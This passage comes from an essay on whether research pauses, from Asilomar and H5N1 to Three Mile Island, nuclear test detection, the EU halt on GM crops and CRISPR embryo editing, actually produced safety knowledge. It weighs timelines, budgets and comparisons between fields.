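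The rules that replaced the moratorium caused more of the delay than the moratorium itself. In the preface to his later memoir, Fredrickson complains that the rules agreed at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". He was unusually well placed to know, because he directed NIH while it wrote and then revised its own version of the rules. By 1977, two years after Asilomar, NIH had two P4 facilities almost ready, and Time reported that experiments with animal tumour viruses would begin that summer.

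On 31 May 1977 an infant resident of Frederick, Maryland, sued to stop the work at Fort Detrick. In July the two sides agreed that NIH would wait until it had finished an environmental impact statement. NIH finished the statement in November, and early in 1978 Smith allowed the experiment to go ahead. The wait was roughly as long as the whole moratorium.

Public alarm about recombinant DNA may have sped up safety research by helping NIH justify paying for the experiment, but it also led a family to go to court to prevent it.

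NIH was also slow to organise other research on the risks. In its July 1974 letter, Berg's committee had asked for a programme of experiments to evaluate the hazards. Talbot dates NIH's first proposed plan for one to April 1979, almost five years later, when NIH had already relaxed its rules. The seven-month pause evidently did not create much urgency about measuring the danger.

### Did the guidelines make the experiment possible?

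A defender of the moratorium could reply that it led to the NIH guidelines, which allowed the polyoma team to work safely, so the pause deserves credit even though the experiment came years later. Smith's ruling gives this reply some support. He found no substantial risk partly because the bacteria were unlikely to escape from a P4 laboratory and would die if they did. Without those precautions he might have stopped the experiment.

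Biologists asked for guidelines a year before the moratorium, and NIH's committee wrote them after it. In the summer of 1973 the biologists at a conference on nucleic acids wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, asking it to study the hazards and "recommend specific actions or guidelines". They did not ask anybody to stop work. NIH's committee first met the day after Asilomar, and the guidelines came out in the summer of 1976.

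The stop could still have sped things up. Little happened in the year after the 1973 request, while NIH had interim rules within eight months of the 1974 letter. But the letter also asked for a conference and a committee, and those requests alone might have had the same effect. We can't separate their effect from the stop's using the dates.

Another question is whether the polyoma experiment needed such strict rules. The National Cancer Institute already had safety rules for tumour viruses, and the virus panel at Asilomar initially thought these were enough for the vast majority of such experiments. Lewis disagreed and wrote his own minority report, asking for safer carriers of the DNA first. A day later the panel changed its position and recommended biological containment for work with bacteria.

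European biologists thought NIH was being far too careful. They carried out their own polyoma experiment, and Ken Murray of Edinburgh went to Porton Down, a British government laboratory with high-containment rooms, for the work. John Tooze, a former director of EMBO, the European Molecular Biology Organization, recalls its committee concluding that NIH's approach was "just madness". They argued that virus particles have evolved to infect animals, so keeping tubes of them was the most dangerous way to study a virus, and that its genes were much safer inside *E. coli*.

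Biologists could have made that argument in 1974, because it needs no new experiment. Tooze put EMBO's view to NIH in December 1977, and at NIH's suggestion the two organisations held a workshop at Ascot, England, in early 1978. Tooze thinks the workshop was a turning point in relaxing the rules. Murray's experiment was also done after Asilomar, under strict containment, so it does not show what would have happened without a moratorium. It does suggest that biologists could have measured the risk without every precaution NIH adopted.

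The moratorium therefore deserves some credit for how researchers did the polyoma experiment, mainly because it helped lead to the weakened bacteria they used, but much less for what they found. That strain, χ1776, would have behaved the same way if Curtiss had built it at NIH's request without a moratorium.

The evidence better supports the claim about order. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on NIH's committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together set recombinant DNA research back by two or three years at most. If the delay was two years, biologists in 1979 would have been doing experiments they could otherwise have done in 1977, but with the polyoma results available to them. The same rules clearly delayed the polyoma experiment somewhat too, which reduces this gain.

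For cloning tumour viruses, the stop arguably lasted much longer than seven months, because American biologists who wanted to do the riskiest work had to wait for P4 laboratories. If we date its end to 1978, the Falmouth meeting took place during the stop, and NIH made the polyoma team one of the first exceptions. Unlike the 1974 halt, this longer one exempted research on the hazard. If anything in this history supports pausing, it is probably the longer restriction.

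Pauses can be an effective way to produce rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend for six months any recombinant DNA research that required the two higher levels of containment. It appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. Talbot notes that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, and the council agreed the next month.

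The dates fit, and it is hard to imagine the board existing without the dispute that led to the moratorium. But the board's job was to decide what the city should allow, and it discovered nothing about the risk that biologists didn't already know.

### Pig tissue in people

Xenotransplantation means putting living animal tissue, often from pigs, into people. Pigs carry the DNA of certain retroviruses in their own genomes, so farmers can't get rid of these viruses by keeping the animals clean. In March 1997 researchers in London reported that pig retroviruses could infect human cells in the laboratory. In October the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put trials of pig tissue on hold until the companies and hospitals running them could test for the virus. It allowed the first trials to resume within months.

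The largest study of the danger to patients came out in August 1999. Researchers tested 160 people who had received living pig tissue, some as much as 12 years earlier, and found no pig retrovirus infections. If the tests would have caught every infection, this result makes it unlikely that more than about 2 per cent of such patients become infected. (When something has happened to none of *n* people, the usual estimate of this upper limit is 3 divided by *n*.) That is reassuring for each patient, but less so for everybody else if the virus could spread from one person to another.

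Many of the 160 patients had received their pig tissue before the hold, so the evidence came largely from years when treatment was not paused. Researchers could not have done the study so soon if doctors had waited for proof of safety before treating anyone. A hold imposed in the late 1980s would have protected those patients from a possible infection, but it would also have left few people to examine.

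The hold may also have helped by giving companies a good reason to develop reliable tests for the virus, since they could not resume their trials without them. Doctors could use the same tests to follow up earlier patients. But the London finding, which led the FDA to impose the hold, had already given companies and doctors a reason to want tests seven months earlier. The finding is therefore a confounder, and we can't work out from publication dates how much it would have achieved without the hold. It would be more useful to know when work on the tests started. The finding would have prompted any work that began before October 1997, although the hold might have sped up its completion.

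### Bird flu in ferrets

In 2011 two laboratories, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, made versions of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could pass between ferrets through the air. Scientists use ferrets because they catch flu in much the way people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. The experiments set off a fierce argument about whether journals should publish the details. In January 2012 a group of leading flu researchers, including the heads of both laboratories, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments. They did not end it until January 2013.

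Researchers did the experiments in the Wisconsin and Rotterdam papers before the pause began, and the argument about publishing them was the reason for the pause. Because the Wisconsin paper appeared in May 2012 and the Rotterdam paper in June, anyone going by publication dates would mistake them for the main scientific results of the pause.

The pause did give governments time to write policy, which was one of its stated aims. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review the research they funded for experiments that somebody could misuse. The World Health Organization issued advice on laboratory safety for H5N1 transmission work. In February 2013, just after the pause ended, the US health department set out conditions for funding further experiments. These measures may have made an accident less likely, but a funding condition is not evidence of how easily the virus could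 become contagious in people.

New findings about the hazard are harder to find. The best candidate is a modelling study, published alongside the Rotterdam paper, that estimated how close the strains then circulating in nature were to the ones that spread between ferrets. The modellers used virus sequences and the mutations the two laboratories had already identified. They didn't need the pause for this work, although the publicity may have encouraged them.

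Meanwhile the researchers could not do the transmission experiments that would have shown which mutations mattered most. The Rotterdam group returned to the question afterwards and published a shorter list of the important mutations in 2014. As with polyoma, the pause delayed a direct measurement of the danger. The trade-off was worse for flu, because the researchers were deliberately making a human pathogen easier to catch, while the polyoma team could use a virus that was harmless to people. Some critics thought the world was better off not knowing which flu mutations mattered most.

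The following table sorts the results by when researchers finished the work, and not by when they published it.

| Stop | Finished before | Finished during | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain recombinant DNA experiments, July 1974 to February 1975 | Review of tumour viruses and contaminated polio vaccine (January 1973) | Design on paper for a safer phage. Evidence on K-12 and plasmids was ready by the end of the stop and may be earlier | χ1776 (approved 1976); cauliflower virus experiment (April 1977); Falmouth consensus (June 1977); polyoma experiments (published 1979) |
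| US trials of pig tissue, from October 1997 until the first resumed within months | Infection of human cells by pig retroviruses (March 1997); treatment of many of the patients in the 1999 study | Tests for the virus that allowed trials to resume, though work on them may have begun earlier | Study of 160 patients (August 1999) |
| H5N1 transmission experiments, January 2012 to January 2013 | Both ferret experiments (published May and June 2012) | Modelling of strains in nature (June 2012), though work on it may have begun earlier | Shorter list of important mutations (2014) |

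## Evidence from budgets: accidents, new money and programmes already running

Most safety research can't begin until somebody agrees to pay for it, which can happen years before there is a result to publish. If we know who agreed to pay, when and why, we can often say more about what caused the research than if we only know when it finished.

Suppose a school closes its gym for a term and pays surveyors £5,000 that year to check the ceiling. Minutes of the governors' meetings would show whether the governors approved the money before the closure, or only after a ceiling tile fell on a teacher. The accounts would show whether the school spent more on all its buildings that year, in which case the gym may have just received its share of the increase.

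Spending records from governments and companies have two drawbacks as evidence. They measure effort rather than knowledge, so a large budget may have produced very little. Agencies can also move money from one kind of safety research to another, which makes a new topic look well funded without increasing total spending.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed and the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but little radioactivity got out.

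The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, then stopped issuing operating licences for new ones. In February 1980 it let the first of them load fuel and run at low power, and in August it approved the first for full power. The pause did not apply to the roughly 70 reactors that already had licences. Most of these kept running, though a few from the same manufacturer as the damaged reactor had to shut temporarily while their owners made changes.

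Within weeks of the accident, the electricity companies set up the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center to work out what had happened and what it meant for other plants. In December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and passes on lessons from mishaps. INPO is mainly an institution, but its studies of mishaps count as safety knowledge.

Many of the companies that funded these bodies had reactors running. The licensing pause cost them nothing at those plants, but a second accident could have closed them all. The accident is therefore a better explanation than the pause for why the companies paid. It is also the clearest example in this history of an accident causing both a pause and the research that followed.

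The government also spent more. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) increased significantly between 1979 and 1981, and that the agency hired 146 inspectors. An NRC-held summary of Senate amendments mentions an authorisation of $485.2 million for fiscal 1982 and a $10 million cut in spending authority. But the NRC's budget also paid for inspection and licensing, so these totals can't show how much more it spent on learning about safety.

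Some of the money was not new. In a letter to a House subcommittee in June 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) recalled its earlier warning that acting on the lessons of the accident would mean redirecting that year's budget. The total budget would be the same wherever the redirected money came from. If it came from licensing work that the NRC had paused, the pause helped to fund what followed and deserves some credit. If it came from other safety research, the gain was smaller than it looked.

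### Small leaks

The main scientific lesson of Three Mile Island was that a small leak could destroy a reactor if operators misunderstood it. The idea predated the accident. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, a government project led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had estimated that small leaks contributed more to the risk than breaks in the largest pipes, and that operators' mistakes mattered a great deal. In September 1977 the same kind of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. They noticed the open valve in time, and the reactor was running at low power.

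The government also had somewhere to study small leaks. The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor in Idaho was a small reactor whose cooling water researchers could drain on purpose. Work on it had begun in the 1960s, and researchers ran the first draining test with a nuclear core in December 1978, three months before the accident. That test simulated a break in a very large pipe, which regulators had long treated as the main accident to design against. After Three Mile Island, the researchers gave priority to small leaks and ran their first small-leak test with a nuclear core in November 1979.

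Tests in late 1980 compared switching off the main coolant pumps early in a small leak with leaving them on. With the pumps on, the reactor lost more water, but the moving mixture of steam and water kept the core cool. If the pumps then stopped, too little water might be left to cover the core. This is roughly what had happened in Pennsylvania, where the operators ran the pumps for over an hour before turning them off.

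Anyone writing instructions for operators would want to know this, and the accident made the question urgent. But the test reactor in Idaho and its staff were already in place. The researchers could have drained the reactor whether or not the NRC was licensing new power stations, and full-power licensing had resumed by the time they did the pump tests. Congress stayed interested in the results even longer. Senator James McClure of Idaho proposed an amendment for fiscal 1982 that would have required the NRC to review the LOFT findings in detail.

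Similarly, a bill before the U.S. Congress (1981) included money for a long-term plan to develop better safety systems, under a provision Congress had added to the law in 1977. The same bill would have allowed temporary operating licences, so some legislators evidently wanted both more safety research and shorter delays.

### Did the licensing pause add anything?

The pause could have helped by freeing NRC staff from reviewing applications. It also gave the owners of finished reactors a good reason to answer the NRC's questions quickly, because they were paying interest on plants that earned nothing. If either effect was large, a country that was equally alarmed but kept issuing licences should have learned noticeably less.

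France continued its enormous building programme after the accident at Three Mile Island and connected several new reactors to its grid in 1980. Its reactors were based on an American design, so its engineers took the accident seriously. While the country went on opening reactors, they began to develop a new kind of emergency procedure in direct response to the confusion at Three Mile Island. Under this procedure, operators respond to the physical state of the reactor, such as its pressure and the amount of water in it, without first having to work out which accident they are facing.

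France's experience shows that engineers could do serious work on the accident without a national halt to licensing. It doesn't show how much the world would have learned if the United States had not paused, because France could also use whatever the Americans found out.

West Germany is a less useful comparison because it already had something like a pause of its own, for different reasons. The accident did not lead it to stop licensing, and a new reactor at Philippsburg began to supply electricity in May 1979. But court cases, and a demand that owners show what they would do with their waste, had already held up the construction of new reactors for about two years. The government had commissioned a national version of the Reactor Safety Study in 1976. Its first results, which also showed that small leaks accounted for much of the risk, came out in August 1979, so most of the work must have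 been done before the accident.

The American pause more plausibly changed the order of events. A handful of reactors that were ready or nearly ready to start had to wait, and their owners made some changes before switching them on. Without the pause, they would have made those changes later, with the reactors running. This was a real benefit, but only for those few reactors, while about 70 others kept running as researchers studied the accident. The budget figures are not enough to determine how much risk the delay avoided.

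### Paying to detect nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and the United States two weeks later. The safety knowledge governments most wanted during this moratorium was how to distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake at a distance of thousands of kilometres. If they couldn't, a country might break a permanent ban without getting caught.

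In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva, concluded that detecting tests would be fairly easy, and designed a simple system of monitoring stations. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US Defense Department's research arm, later commissioned a history of itself, which describes how American explosions that summer and autumn upset this conclusion. Some showed that high-altitude tests were hard to detect, and a series called Hardtack exposed problems with detecting underground tests. The Hardtack explosions were among the last the United States carried out before the moratorium, so weapons testing had already produced evidence that governments knew too little about how to detect it.

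On 28 December 1958 James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel on detecting underground nuclear tests, chaired by the physicist Lloyd Berkner. The State Department had suggested the panel because doubts about detection threatened to slow the talks on a test ban. The panel recommended intensive research. In April 1959 Killian and other officials assigned this research to the Defense Department, and in September the secretary of defence passed it to ARPA, which issued its first order for work a month later.

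The programme became known as Vela, and the part that dealt with underground explosions was Vela Uniform. ARPA's original instructions listed seven tasks, including equipping a worldwide network of earthquake stations with standard instruments, testing the kind of station proposed at Geneva, and finding out what inspectors could learn by visiting the site of a suspected explosion.

### From half a million dollars to tens of millions

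Seismology badly needed the money. The National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation* calls the field relatively primitive before Vela, with a handful of dedicated workers and usually very little equipment. At the end of the Second World War, most observatories lacked properly calibrated instruments. Conditions were slowly improving before Vela. Crystal clocks had solved the problem of accurate timing, and in 1956 and 1957 Columbia University's Lamont observatory installed new instruments at widely separated sites. The designers of Vela's network later drew on that experience.

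Federal spending on earthquake research rose nearly sixtyfold, from about $500,000 in 1957 to almost $30 million in 1961, according to the National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs*. Some of the research might have happened eventually without Vela, but nobody had planned to fund it on anything like this scale.

The increase came in two steps. ARPA began in fiscal 1960 with money from emergency funds and other programmes. In May 1960 Eisenhower announced a major expansion. *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961) described a $10 million effort that had grown to a rate of about $66 million a year, making it the largest American project in the earth sciences at the time.

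Later figures come from the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) and from a Defense Department budget sheet in the U.S. State Department's *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965*. They cover different things, so the figures in the table below don't form a single series.

| Period | Amount | What it covers | Source |
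|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | About $0.5 million | All federal earthquake research | National Academies |
| Fiscal 1960 | About $8 million | Vela, from emergency and transferred funds | ARPA |
| Fiscal 1960 | $10 million | Vela Uniform | Bates |
| Fiscal 1961 | About $40 million | Vela, added to ARPA's original request | ARPA |
| Fiscal 1961 | Rate of about $66 million a year | Vela Uniform | Bates |
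| 1961 | Almost $30 million | All federal research in seismology | National Academies |
| Fiscal 1964 | $51 million | ARPA's research on monitoring the 1963 test-ban treaty | U.S. State Department |
| Fiscal 1965 | $62 million proposed | The same | U.S. State Department |
| 1959 to 1969 | $202 million in total | Seismology for test detection, including the station networks | National Research Council |
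| 1970 | $31 million | ARPA's seismic research | National Research Council |
| 1979 | $8 million | The same | National Research Council |
| 1983 | $18 million | The same | National Research Council |

### Treaty talks or moratorium?

The money came because of the treaty talks. The abstract of a longer paper by Bates, *VELA UNIFORM, THE NATION’S QUEST FOR BETTER DETECTION OF UNDERGROUND NUCLEAR EXPLOSIONS*, explains that American policy was to sign a test ban only if there was an effective way to police it. A government with that policy needs detection research whether or not anybody is testing.

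The talks also help to explain the moratorium. In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the day negotiations began. The confounder here was a diplomatic effort rather than an accident, and it led governments both to stop testing and to pay seismologists.

The best reason to give the moratorium some credit is that the talks might have failed without it. If the United States and the Soviet Union had kept testing bombs throughout 1959, Eisenhower might have lost interest in a treaty and never approved the expansion of May 1960. The budget figures can't rule this out, because both the first money and the large increase arrived during the moratorium.

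Funding continued after testing resumed in 1961. ARPA still had $51 million for monitoring research in fiscal 1964 and wanted more for the following year. Federal support for seismology did not begin to fall until 1964, a decline the National Academies attribute to Vela Uniform achieving its goals. ARPA's seismic research continued for decades alongside US underground testing, and the National Research Council says that successive treaties made its goals more demanding. The programme evidently did not need a moratorium to keep going, though the moratorium may have helped to start it.

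The research may also have influenced the moratorium. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the bombs, bitterly opposed restrictions on testing. Herbert York, the Defense Department's head of research, told ARPA's historians that he and George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, "personally kept the moratorium going" by rebutting claims that the country had to start testing again. One of their opponents' arguments was that detection was uncertain, and a large research programme under York's control gave supporters of the moratorium a way to answer it. The programme also hindered preparations to resume testing by taking over a tunnel at the Nevada test site that weapons scientists had planned to keep ready.

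### A stop that removed the data

The worldwide network is Vela's best-known achievement. *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* puts it at about 115 stations at its peak in the early 1970s, spread over most of the non-communist world. Technicians installed most of them after testing had resumed. Governments were not much better at detecting explosions when testing resumed than they had been when the moratorium began. The moratorium lasted almost three years, but ARPA issued no orders for work during the first year.

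Most of the money also came after the moratorium. ARPA's figures give Vela about $48 million for fiscal 1960 and 1961 together, and those two years cover nearly all of the moratorium that remained once the programme began. Even if all of it had gone to seismology, it would be less than a quarter of the $202 million that the government spent on seismology by 1970. The share would still be less than two fifths using Bates's higher figures and assuming that spending stayed at $66 million for the whole year.

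The moratorium also stopped the nuclear explosions that seismologists most needed to study. They can be told the place, time and size of a bomb test, whereas they have to work out where and when an earthquake happened from the same signals they are trying to understand. The original plan for Vela therefore included underground nuclear explosions as well as chemical ones, but nobody set off a nuclear explosion for the programme until after the moratorium.

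Researchers did what they could with chemical explosives. In early 1959 American physicists calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Researchers tested this in a Louisiana salt mine between December 1959 and March 1960, in a project called Cowboy. The tests confirmed that muffling worked, but the largest charges were about a ton, thousands of times less powerful than a typical bomb. The first nuclear test of the idea came in December 1966, when a small bomb was exploded in a Mississippi salt cavity that an earlier bomb had made. The cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70.

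When nuclear weapons testing resumed, seismologists could collect data from the explosions without paying for the bombs. United Electrodynamics' *AARDVARK. Long Range Seismic Measurements of VELA UNIFORM Project 8.4* reports the strength and travel times of the seismic waves that distant stations recorded from a nuclear test in Nevada in May 1962. The company wrote similar reports on other tests from the same period. The pause in testing had stopped the most direct way of learning to recognise a nuclear explosion, just as the pauses in polyoma and bird flu work stopped the most direct way of measuring those hazards.

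A moratorium with an exception for research explosions might have avoided some of this loss. American and Soviet diplomats discussed such an exception but couldn't agree on how each side would check that the other wasn't using the explosions to improve its weapons.

### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

From late 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops or foods. A group of member states blocked approvals until the EU had stricter rules, though no law required the pause. Farmers could keep growing the few crops already approved, and companies could still apply for field trials, but they applied for far fewer than before.

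The European Commission, which runs the EU's research programmes, has published two reviews of the relevant research, one covering 1985 to 2000 and the other 2001 to 2010. *Commission presents GMO research projects*, an announcement on the Commission's research news service, CORDIS, gives the totals from the first review. The totals for the later period are in *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010). The annual averages below are each total divided by the number of years, counting the first period as 15 years.

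| | 1985 to 2000 | 2001 to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 81 | 50 |
| EU funding | About €70 million | About €200 million |
| Funding per year | €4.7 million | €20 million |
| Projects per year | 5.4 | 5 |
| Funding per project | €0.9 million | €4 million |

Spending per year was 4.3 times as high in the second period, but the number of projects per year hardly changed. Almost all the increase came from larger projects, and the EU was moving towards larger projects in every field after 2002. The increase is therefore not strong evidence that the halt, or even the controversy, brought in money.

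The EU was also spending more on research overall. Its research money comes in multi-year packages called Framework Programmes. The first, for 1984 to 1987, was worth less than €4 billion. The fifth and sixth were worth roughly €15 billion and €18 billion, and the seventh was worth roughly €50 billion but ran for seven years. If we spread each package evenly over its years, average annual spending was about 2.3 times as high in 2001 to 2010 as in 1985 to 2000. Spending on GM organism research therefore grew nearly twice as fast as the whole budget. If it had only kept pace, it would have been about €10.7 million a year in the second period instead of €20 million.

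Some of the remaining amount, about €9 million a year, is probably due to how the Commission counted. The first review, the European Commission's *EC-sponsored research on safety of genetically modified organisms*, covered projects explicitly about safety and a few others with important implications for it. The second has a broader scope. Nine of its 50 projects are in a chapter on biofuels and other industrial materials, including work on rubber and fast-growing poplars. Another was about whether European consumers buy GM food. Even the chapter on environmental effects includes a project mainly meant to protect rice from a fungus, although its researchers also studied how the new genes might spread to weedy rice.

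If a little under half of the €200 million went to work that the first review would have left out, the remaining safety research grew no faster than the EU's research budget. That share seems high, but we can't rule it out without a figure for each project. The second review may also undercount safety research, since it calls its 50 projects "selected". The Commission puts its total spending on GM safety since 1982 at more than €300 million, about €30 million more than the two reviews combined.

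Ten-year averages are too coarse to isolate the effect of a halt that lasted five and a half years. The halt covers roughly the last two years of the first period and the first three and a half of the second, so more than six years of the second period came after approvals had resumed. A rise that began in 1999 would suggest a different cause from one that began in 2007, but both would produce the same average.

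### Public alarm and the rules that ended the halt

The Commission was funding research on GM safety long before the halt, and says it started this research in response to concern among politicians and the public. Some of the projects in the second review also received funding early. The first two projects the review describes have contract numbers from 1999 and started in February and March 2000. They belonged to the Fifth Framework Programme, which the Commission had proposed in 1997. One aim of a third 1999 contract, described by CORDIS, was to coordinate GM food safety testing that was already under way.

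Public alarm probably explains much of both the halt and the research. In 1996 British officials admitted that people could catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef, and many Europeans stopped trusting official assurances about food. American GM soya began to arrive the same year. In the 2010 review, the Commission says it launched many of the projects to address public concerns, which it ranks above the scientific unknowns.

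Scientists might not have done this research without outside pressure. Marc Van Montagu, a Belgian pioneer of plant genetic engineering, admits in the same review that he and his colleagues had been reluctant to spend time and money studying the environmental effects of GM crops, because they considered moving a gene a modest step compared with ordinary breeding. But the pressure that changed the Commission's priorities came from public opposition, which could have had the same effect if approvals had continued.

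The main effect of the halt itself was probably on which questions researchers studied. The member states that blocked approvals wanted laws on labelling, on tracing GM ingredients through the food supply and on keeping GM crops apart from others. To enforce such laws, regulators needed tests that could detect small amounts of GM material, and they needed to know how far pollen travels between fields. The second review includes several projects on these problems. If the governments would not have got their laws without refusing approvals, the halt deserves some credit for this research.

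Not all of this research was about safety, though. A test that detects GM maize in flour can help withdraw a dangerous product, but it is normally used to check labels. Rules for keeping GM and non-GM crops apart mostly protect farmers who want to sell their harvest as GM-free, and they would be needed even if everybody agreed that the GM crop was harmless.

The Commission concluded that GM organisms are not inherently riskier than the products of conventional plant breeding. It based this on more than 130 projects across both reviews. The first review covered 81 of them, most of which probably began before the halt.

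## Evidence from comparisons: alarm without a stop, and a stop without alarm

Public alarm about genetically modified crops probably caused both Europe's halt on approving them and some of the safety research, so it is hard to separate the halt's effect on research from the alarm's. The two effects are easier to separate in cases where scientists continued work that frightened people, or where governments stopped work for reasons unrelated to any new danger.

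| | Work stopped | Work went on |
|---|---|---|
| New safety alarm about the work | Recombinant DNA, 1974; bird flu transmission, 2012 | Laboratory editing of human embryos, 2015 to 2020; mirror life, from December 2024; AI after the 2023 open letter |
| No new safety alarm about the work | US federal funding for new embryonic stem cell lines, 2001; most university laboratories, spring 2020 | RNA interference, a young field of biology, in the early 2000s |

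In some cases people are alarmed but keep working, and in others work stops without anyone being newly afraid of it. Whichever factor is absent, alarm or paused time, can't explain what happens to research, including any growth in safety research. Defenders of pauses mostly cite cases such as recombinant DNA, where both were present.

Few real cases fit the table perfectly. The 2001 limits, for example, applied only to federal money, so American scientists could continue with other funding.

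### Subtracting one field from another

Suppose two fields each publish 20 papers a year about their own risks, and frightening news comes out about both. Scientists in one field pause their hazardous experiments, while those in the other continue.

| | Risk papers a year before the news | Risk papers a year afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field that paused | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Field that did not pause | 20 | 40 | +20 |
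| Difference | 0 | 10 | +10 |

The paused field gained 30 extra papers a year, and the other field gained 20 without pausing. The paused field would probably have gained about 20 without the pause too, so the pause accounts for at most about 10 of the extra 30. Paused time may account for even fewer, because the pause may also have brought in a grant that paid for some of those 10.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two fields would have changed by the same amount if neither had paused. That assumption is more believable if their counts moved together in the years before the news, though the fields could still have responded to the news differently.

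The assumption often fails because fields tend to pause when people are especially frightened of them. If bad news about the paused field would have raised its count to 47 papers even without a pause, the pause added only three.

Researchers can also move between fields. Suppose both fields would have reached 45 papers without a pause, but the pause attracts people who would have written five risk papers a year in the other field. The counts are now 50 and 40, so the method still gives 10, but the pause has added only five papers to its own field and none overall. The comparison can also understate the pause's effect, if idle scientists leave the paused field and write risk papers in the other one.

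When fields differ in size, it is harder to decide whether to compare the number of papers each gained or their rates of growth. Suppose the paused field went from 20 risk papers to 50, while the comparison field went from 100 to 200. The comparison field gained 70 more papers, so the pause would look harmful. But if alarm tends to double the number of risk papers in a field, the paused field should have reached 40 without a pause, and the pause would account for the other 10. It is best to choose between these methods before seeing the results.

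Finally, a count ignores how important each paper is, so anyone making such a comparison should read the papers too.

### Editing human embryos

CRISPR-Cas9 is a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The cell often changes the DNA as it repairs the cut. If an edited embryo becomes a child, that child may pass the change on to their own children. Biologists call this germline editing.

In March 2015, amid rumours that Chinese scientists had edited human embryos, several groups published warnings. A few scientists wanted laboratories to stop editing embryos altogether, but most were worried about clinical use, which means starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. An international summit that December concluded that laboratory research should continue, but that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He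 Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The following March, 18 scientists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium on clinical use, again with an exception for laboratory research.

Laboratory work therefore continued through two waves of alarm. Many countries already prohibited clinical use, so this case is closer to a stop on the hazardous step while safety research continued.

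One of the three main problems researchers learned about was mosaicism, in which different cells in the same embryo carry different edits. *Limitations of gene editing assessments in human preimplantation embryos*, a 2023 study, explains that scientists usually introduce CRISPR when the embryo is a single cell but check the results days later, when it has four to eight. The cells often differ, probably because CRISPR kept working after the embryo had divided, so a clinic that tested one cell would not know which edits the others carried. The first published gene-editing experiment on human embryos, in April 2015, had already found mosaicism. The researchers did that work before the main warnings, so the warnings can't have led to the finding.

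CRISPR also sometimes deletes much more DNA than intended. The usual test copies a short stretch of DNA around the cut and reads it. If a large deletion has removed the place where the copying starts, the test may pick up only the intact copy of the gene on the partner chromosome, so the cell looks healthy. In 2018 Michael Kosicki and colleagues at the Wellcome Sanger Institute in England looked for such deletions by reading much longer stretches. *Collateral damage and CRISPR genome editing* reports that up to 20 per cent of edits were either deletions of more than 250 letters or more complicated rearrangements. Some of the damage extended several thousand letters from the cut.

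They did this in mouse cells and a human cell line, without human embryos, so a ban on editing embryos would not have prevented the discovery. Alarm about edited babies may not have been needed to prompt it either, because companies and hospitals hoped to use CRISPR to treat patients and so had reason enough to look for damage. Another group found large deletions in about 57 per cent of edited one-cell mouse embryos, according to *The origin of unwanted editing byproducts in gene editing*.

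Because laboratories were still working, they could also correct false alarms. Teboul and Greenfield (2018) recall in *CRISPR-Cas9-Mediated Mutagenesis* an earlier report that CRISPR caused widespread changes far from its target. Other scientists found a flaw in the study's design, and the journal retracted the report.

The third problem, the loss of whole pieces of chromosomes, took embryo research to establish. In 2017 a team reported that human embryos had repaired a disease-causing mutation from the father by copying the mother's healthy version of the gene. They inferred this because they could no longer detect the father's version. Such repair would have been very good news for germline editing, but the father's version would also be undetectable if the piece of chromosome carrying it had been lost.

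Michael Zuccaro and colleagues at Columbia University tested this explanation in a 2020 study. They used sperm from a man with a mutation that causes blindness and cut his version of the gene in the embryos. They looked for markers elsewhere on the chromosome and measured how much DNA was there. *Unintended CRISPR-Cas9 editing outcomes*, a 2023 review, explains that the father's markers were missing because cells had lost part of a chromosome arm, not because they had copied the mother's DNA. About half of the cuts had gone unrepaired.

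Gregorio Alanis-Lobato and colleagues in London found similar damage after cutting a gene on chromosome 6 that early embryos need. The 2023 review *CRISPR-Cas and Its Wide-Ranging Applications* reports that eight of 25 samples had abnormalities on that chromosome. Some had lost or gained segments, and others had gained an entire extra copy. The review also reports deletions of between 4,000 and at least 20,000 DNA letters in 16 per cent of cells.

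The samples are small, and the tests are difficult because a single cell contains so little DNA. The 2023 study of mosaicism still describes the frequency of deletions of several thousand letters in human embryos as undetermined. But the basic finding has held up. *Asymmetric attrition and secondary chromosome destabilization after double-strand breaks*, published in 2026, reports 96 losses of chromosome material in edited human embryos but only 22 matching gains in another cell of the same embryo. The numbers should have been about equal if the missing pieces had ended up in the wrong cell, so most of the DNA seems to have left the embryo's cells altogether. Six of seven stained embryos had shed small fragments containing DNA.

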